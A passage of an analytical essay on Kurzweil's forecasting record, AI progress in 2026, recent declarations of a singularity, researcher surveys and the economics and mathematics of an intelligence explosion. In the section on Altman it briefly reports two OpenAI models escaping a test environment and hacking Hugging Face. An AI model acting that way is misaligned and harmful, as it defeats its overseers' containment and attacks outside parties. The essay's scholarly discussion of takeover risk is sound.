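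"Essentially correct" means that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within another year or two. He defends this allowance by citing a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil writes that Kapor would win the money in that case, but that his own vision of the future would still be right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks machines will never pass, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to plan for 2029 or 2033.

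The total also depends on how he divides the text into predictions. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and declared 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie. Nine months later he counted 147, and his score was 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the scores, and *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* explains the method. Armstrong split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on a Reddit page about the future. Nine of the 18 who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false,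 and together they made 531 assessments. Armstrong gave the forecasts two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers to read words such as "many" and "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity, and not to mark a statement down for being obvious. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, scored nearly the same list under almost the same rules.

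Luu graded a different set, a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure.

| Scorer | Material | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% |
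| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Armstrong's own group called 46% of the statements false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group 57%. The rest they could not decide.

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how everyday words are interpreted. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct by counting the printer on the desk and adding that multi-core chips put several computers in each device. He also stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but Rennie cites a market survey that expected such chips to make up only about a quarter of the memory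 market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Armstrong told his volunteers, roughly, to count a prediction as correct if a person who believed it at the time could have profited from it, and someone who had invested in smart earrings in 1999 because of Kurzweil's forecast would have lost money.

Splitting a forecast into separate statements can raise its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast earned half marks even though its only interesting claim had failed. Another reviewer, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20% and acknowledged that scoring sentence by sentence would have raised it. The statements also depend on one another. If a forecaster says twenty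 times that chips will keep improving, nearly all twenty statements will be right or wrong together.

These percentages mean little without a comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance for claims this specific, but he had no measured rate for chance. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Luu's comparison is more useful because he applied one standard to several people. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%, which makes Kurzweil's 7% ordinary for a professional futurist. Luu found that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and rarely studied their own mistakes, while the better ones knew a field in detail. But he listed the better forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered successes more readily than failures.

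Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. About a quarter of the assessments were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of the five were about virtual reality that people could touch or could not tell from the real thing. Kurzweil scored lower at twenty years than at ten, and many of the misses were things that had not happened yet. If everything took twice as long as he expected in 1999, what he forecast for 2029 would happen in 2059.

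However, a commenter on Armstrong's first post observed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, where speech recognition and machine translation came into everyday use shortly before 2019. His forecast of AGI by 2029 is mainly about software, while his forecast that brains and computers will merge by 2045 also depends on hardware and biology.

### AI in late 2026 against Kurzweil's test

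Of the fields in which Kurzweil's test demands expert performance, AI has come furthest in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample found with AI refuted the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In the autumn OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered Millennium Prizes of a million dollars each. OpenAI has also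 published hundreds of other results on questions that had occupied leading mathematicians and computer scientists, sometimes for decades.

AI has advanced in other fields too. In *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) says that AI systems now write software better and faster than the vast majority of software engineers. He also lists viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, drugs in trials that AI largely designed, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He adds that the same frontier model is used in most of these cases. Kurzweil's definition requires breadth in a single system, and nothing like that existed when he set the date.

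AI has still not met the test, because the test allows no exceptions. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new areas of mathematics, rather than prove or refute statements people have already written down. Expert mathematicians do both. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without the first of these abilities. That makes the achievement more striking, but it doesn't show that AI can do everything expert mathematicians do.

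A second weakness is learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that the progress Patel describes is "not what I am seeing at all". Patel partly agrees. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system such as GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

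Simple physical and visual tasks also remain difficult for AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. People can do both without special training. Difficulty folding laundry counts against Kurzweil if he is held to a computer that can do "anything a human can do", but not if he is held only to an expert in every academic field.

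In mathematics, AI went from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and three years remain until the end of 2029. A gap in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a gap in 2029. But a mathematician or a proof-checking program can establish whether a proof is correct, so developers can train AI on millions of attempts with clear feedback on each. Few experts in medicine, law or management get such feedback on their work, so progress there may be slower.

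### Declarations that the singularity has begun

Since July, several technology executives have said that the singularity is here or close. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* feature *Welcome to the singularity*, describes their shared idea as a turning point at which AI drives change too fast for people to keep up with. The executives differ more in what they mean by the term than this description suggests.

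Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed his position several times. In January 2025 he wrote that he was near the singularity but that it was unclear on which side. That June his essay "The Gentle Singularity" placed humanity past the event horizon. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he was claiming that AI can now improve itself. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An expert cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) denied that the breach proved his claim. By December, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026), he was instead saying that the world is "on the eve" of the singularity and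 asking AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself.

These statements are easier to reconcile given that Altman sees progress as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. On such a curve, data could not show whether a given month falls before the singularity or during it. His version is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change and far from Good's intelligence explosion.

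Elon Musk declared a few days before Altman's podcast that humanity was already in the singularity. He was responding to an online list of recent events, according to *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The list included the Hugging Face attack, the Jacobian counterexample, two other mathematical results and many software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI had found. In this sense, the singularity is a period when startling AI results come every few weeks, which is true of 2026 but doesn't require a loop of self-improvement.

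The payments company Stripe told investors in an August 2026 letter that the singularity had begun. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) made the letter public. Stripe dated the start to 1 January 2026 and had run its business on that assumption for eight months, according to *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (Free Press Journal, 2026). It used the word to mean a major turning point in long-term trends, such as a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies. This definition is much weaker than Good's or Vinge's, since it mentions neither superhuman machines nor machines that improve themselves, but economists could check it against business registrations. Stripe conceded that the word is vague and perhaps overused. It also cited the singularity as a reason not to go public, and *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news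 report, relays a suspicion that this was a convenient excuse.

Clark made the fullest case, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun. Yet he described that evidence, the mathematical and biological results above, as "the first signs that AI systems may be capable" of frontier science, and he expects the general speed-up in the coming years. His evidence therefore supports the claim that a cause of faster progress now exists, but not that progress has already sped up as much as his definition requires.

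Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the most cautious image, saying that humanity stands "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still ahead.

Vinge probably would not have accepted any of these as reports of his singularity, because he described it as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Clark, for example, told his audience in some detail what to expect. All of these speakers run companies that sell AI or sell services to AI firms, and they gain when customers and investors believe that a historic change is under way. Their judgement deserves some weight because they see unreleased systems and internal data, but their declarations add little to the results they cite.

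### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach people with less at stake in a single company. In 2017, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues published the survey most relevant to the intelligence explosion. They wrote to everyone with a paper at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. They presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

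| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought the reverse. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so the answers don't indicate when that might happen. They are also badly out of date as a measure of what experts think today, because they come from a time when no AI system could write a working program of any length. They do show that the argument was never a fringe belief among people who build these systems, though it never had majority support.

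Four informal polls by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date between 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. AI Impacts later asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for an even chance moved 13 years earlier in about one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. But when the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

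A September 2025 review of fifteen years of surveys found that most scientists and industry experts expected AGI by 2100. A later analysis found that the usual answer in current surveys was around 2040. These pooled figures mix different definitions of AGI and include older answers, which make the date later. More importantly, all of these surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026.

It is also unclear how much weight to give expert opinion on this question. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' forecasts of AI looked no different from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed with her. The correction removes a reason to ignore the experts, though nobody yet knows whether their dates for AGI are accurate.

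### Individual forecasts at the end of 2026

Patel's recent change of mind is the most striking. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In the essay of 13 November he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year". That is nearly Kurzweil's test and within a year of Kurzweil's date, although Patel's reasoning was different. He had watched AI master well-defined mathematical problems and concluded that AI research consists largely of similar problems. Researchers can often find out by experiment which method trains a better model, so a deep new theory matters less in AI research than in mathematics.

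Patel's argument has two steps, and the mathematical results support the first better than the second. The first is that persistence and wide reading will help AI research as they helped with proofs, which may well be true. The second is that AI will reach expert level in every field within about three years, which requires automated research to solve the learning problems that Patel says today's models have. His forecast moved by several years over three months of news, so a few disappointing months could presumably move it back.

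Erdil is more doubtful. In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance, and at one point 10 to 20%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, the same year that Moravec gave in 1998 for human-level AI. His two estimates are for different events, since full automation could arrive gradually without an explosion. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of that explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research during 2027.

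Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looks at an even shorter period. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

Patel remarks that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on more than he expected, and that either probability is high enough to demand a plan. He has a point in practice, since few people would ignore a one-in-five chance of such an event within three years. The two forecasters disagree about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of computing power. Both accept that AI will help to improve AI. Kokotajlo expects the improvements to build on one another through many rounds, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that they would produce ten years of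 progress in six months before the process petered out.

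## The argument that a machine able to design machines would set off an explosion

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a step that Good took for granted in 1965. He wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Philosophers and economists have since criticized the argument. Its weak point is an unstated assumption about how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Some objections challenge that assumption, while others, including a few of the best known, show only that the explosion would come later or be limited in size, even if they are correct.

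### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good needed only a few sentences for the argument, which breaks down into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine could design a still better one, and so on.
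5. So machine intelligence would rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason, which Good had not, why the machine could design one better than itself. He argued that if people designed the first such machine, it lies within the range of what people can design. Since the machine is a better designer than people are, it can go beyond that range and design a better machine, as long as there is any room for improvement.

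Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 to 4, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations multiply intelligence about 117-fold. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Steps 1 to 4 hold in both cases. To reach step 5, Good must also assume that each gain in intelligence produces at least an equal further gain, but he neither states this assumption nor argues for it.

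He comes closest in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. This is an optimistic guess about returns, but it concerns the return on money and covers only the step just above the human level.

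A parody of the argument shows how much it depends on the missing premise. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), credits the parody to a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would accept this, because pupils' brains can absorb only so much. Since the two arguments have the same form, any difference in their strength must come from facts about designing machines.

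### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
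3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are events or choices that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers expects human-level AI because the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Whether this leads to AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. For example, getting better at reproduction does not produce more intelligent children, and a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought that improving machine learning would produce more intelligent systems,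 and AI's rapid progress in mathematics suggests that he was right.

The third premise contains the step missing from Good's argument. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis does not have to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If returns collapsed after that, it would make little difference to people.

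The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each machine to surpass its maker by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone could build machines that meet the definitions. Chalmers recognised the problem. He thought the argument might depend largely on proportionality, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

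If every generation takes equally long, proportionality alone produces at most exponential growth. Chalmers therefore considers a separate "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and so on, so speed grows hyperbolically and would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near them.

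He lists what could prevent an explosion:

- *Structural obstacles.* Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles.* The ability that compounds, such as programming, might not bring other important abilities with it, such as solving social problems.
- *Defeaters.* A disaster or a shortage of energy or money might stop the process, or people and machines might decline to build successors or actively prevent others from doing so.

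Only the structural obstacles count against Good's reasoning, though the others could still make his forecast wrong. Good had already considered one of the others, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually with new equipment. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will or deliberate prevention. But when he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

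### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) restated the missing premise as a question about investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gains when it uses thought to improve its own thinking.

He introduces the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. Each neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

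The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, but the example illustrates the difference between two quantities that people often confuse when discussing AI. They are the return on each round of improvement, which determines whether the process keeps going, and the generation time, or how long one round takes, which determines whether anyone has time to react.

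Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes for AI:

| Outcome | *k* | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Linear gains require exponentially more computing power | Self-improvement soon stalls |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it grows about exponentially | Growth quickens gradually as AI gets cheaper |
| Explosion | Well above 1, with short rounds | People could never reinvest discoveries in larger or faster brains, but an AI could | One AI improves vastly in a short time |

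Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder for evolution to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even a careful version would be about natural selection improving brains, and the returns may be very different when engineers improve software.

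### Complexity, surroundings, limits and human choice

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, published in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045, which they said would require a massive acceleration in brain science. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they compared the problem to simulating a bird. Even with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy, a programmer would still have to know how the parts work together in flight.

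They thought the necessary software would take too long to develop by any of three routes: understanding the brain, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* concludes that their essay offers too little evidence to judge this, since it gives no comparable measures of how fast each field was moving or how far it had to go.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen mainly by arguing that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, and that much of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. This limits how long the genetic instructions for a brain can be, but it doesn't show that scientists can understand the brain quickly, because short instructions can produce something very hard to analyse.

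Chalmers had a better reply, which he gave to another critic, the engineer Igor Aleksander. He pointed out that machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, without a complete theory of the mind. AI has since advanced a long way by that route, so slow progress in neuroscience is now weak evidence about AI. Allen and Greaves also granted that a singularity "might one day occur", so their objection is about timing.

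In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and surroundings, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would add little to that ability. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

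Chalmers had answered a similar point about bodies and culture in 2012, arguing that if intelligence needs them, engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family does not learn algebra, so brains matter as well as surroundings. These replies work against the claim that no machine could become much more intelligent than people, but less well against Chollet's observation about science. If improvement depends on a whole civilisation of laboratories, factories and institutions, a single clever machine might add little, and the likely outcome would be Yudkowsky's combustion.

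Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and founded a company that studies the neocortex, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that a self-improving machine would run into limits on the size and speed of computers. People would end up in the same place, he said, and "just get there a bit faster". He is right that nothing can improve without end, but Good's conclusion requires only that the limit be far above human intelligence. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to the maximum. Even if it had, he argues, speed and numbers would still make a great difference. The main disagreement is over how much faster progress would be, and Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

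The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that technology is "not an autonomous process", because people design it, pay for it and decide how to use it. He also thinks that belief in an inevitable singularity is bad politics, since a society that doubts human agency will give people less power over their own lives. These points count against Kurzweil's confidence that the trend will continue. Chalmers's argument already allows for them, because a decision not to build AI+ is one of his defeaters. Lanier's description becomes less accurate as machines take over more of AI research.

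### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that AI could approach the human level. He doubts the missing premise, that AI's intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude.

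He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so people should give it little credence until its defenders produce strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, though the long acceleration of population and output makes feedback-driven growth somewhat less extraordinary than he suggests. But it is a poor guide to what deserves attention. Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

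Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research; by the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. In computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and firms sustained Moore's law only by spending far more on research. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, he says, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

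Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, however, if research effort grows fast enough to make up for them. Chip firms needed 18 times as much research effort to sustain Moore's law over those 43 years, but doubling every two years for that long multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Human researchers had to supply the extra effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and their useful effort had grown even a thousandth as much as the number of transistors, it would have grown about 3,000-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of the singularity build diminishing returns into their models.

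The weak point in that reply is the step from transistors to useful research effort, which Thorstad also attacks. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say they have.

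The results for chess and Go partly reflect the scale used to measure them. Elo points measure players' strength, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The relevant scale for the feedback loop is how much a machine's ability contributes to improving AI. More computing power can also run more copies of a machine without making any of them cleverer.

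Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects such a bottleneck in AI, because new hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he thinks one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, since a tenfold limit would rule out an overnight jump to superintelligence but still allow ten years of AI progress in one year.

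Thorstad's argument from physical limits resembles Hawkins's but gives more detail about the obstacles engineers meet before reaching them. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Engineers sometimes find a way round such obstacles, as they did when AI computing moved to highly parallel chips, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look for one.

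Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the positive case for proportionality. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. There is also no reason to call Turing's advantage small. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger assumption, that improvement gets easier as a machine becomes more intelligent. He supported it by supposing that roughly constant effort had produced a steady doubling of capacity, in line with Moore's law, but the effort behind Moore's law had risen 18-fold.

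Thorstad concludes that nobody has given good enough reasons to place substantial confidence in an intelligence explosion, though he does not claim that one is physically impossible.

### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Good's stated premises are compatible with a fizzle, a combustion or an explosion. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine specifies how good it is at design, but not how hard the next design will be. That depends on facts about AI research that a definition can't settle and nobody could have known in 1965: how quickly ideas run out, how much additional ability helps in finding new ones, and which scarce inputs limit progress.

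*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation of AI research as enough to cause an explosion. In the paper's models, progress could still slow down even if machines did all the research, because returns might diminish fast enough or computing power or data might run short. The paper examines when self-sustaining acceleration would occur, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

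Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop could sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. On these figures, the gain would have to rise by about two-thirds to reach the threshold. They see ample evidence that it has been rising lately, but warn that the uncertainty in both their data and their model is vast, and that a loop that crossed the threshold could fall back below it once it hit a bottleneck.

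## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's fizzle, combustion and explosion correspond roughly to different values of the exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, where A is AI capability or efficiency. A standard equation from the economics of research ties p to how much effort researchers duplicate and how quickly they run out of easy ideas, both of which economists can try to measure. The growth equation also assumes that each improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if improvement takes time, AI can still progress faster than any exponential, but its capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter.

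### Three solutions of the growth equation

Set k = 1, measure time in years and start with A = 1, so that A begins by growing at the same rate whatever p is. The solutions for three values of p are:

- p = 0.8: A = (1 + t/5)<sup>5</sup>
- p = 1: A = e<sup>t</sup>
- p = 1.2: A = 1/(1 − t/5)<sup>5</sup>

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
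| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | 312 million |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The difference comes from how the doubling time changes. When p is 1, A doubles every 8.3 months. When p is 0.8, the first doubling takes 8.9 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years.

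Even when growth fizzles in this equation, it continues. With p = 0.8, A reaches 243 after ten years and keeps rising forever, because the equation has no term that caps it. A model in which self-improvement stops at some level would need such a term.

### Deriving the exponent from the economics of research

In 1995 the economist Charles I. Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas, and several recent models of AI research start from it:

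dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when an AI needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually assume a lower value, because researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, doubling the workforce raises progress by only 52%.

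The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a constant workforce improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.4, that percentage falls by 24% each time efficiency doubles. A constant human workforce therefore gives p = 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever β is positive. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to growth in the population that produces it.

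AI changes the equation because it can do the research itself. If C is the computing power available for research, then the amount of AI labour is C multiplied by A, since an AI that needs half the computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L by CA gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with k = δC<sup>λ</sup> and p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β exceeds 1. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling the AI workforce leads to more than one doubling of efficiency, which then more than doubles the workforce.

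With λ = 0.6, a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.75 and p = 0.8, and a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.5 and p = 1.2. These are the slow and explosive cases in the table. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write the relation as p = 1 + β(r − 1) in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Whether p is above or below 1 therefore depends only on r, but how far it is from 1 also depends on β. If r is 1.5 and β is only 0.1, p is 1.05 and the explosion takes much longer to develop.

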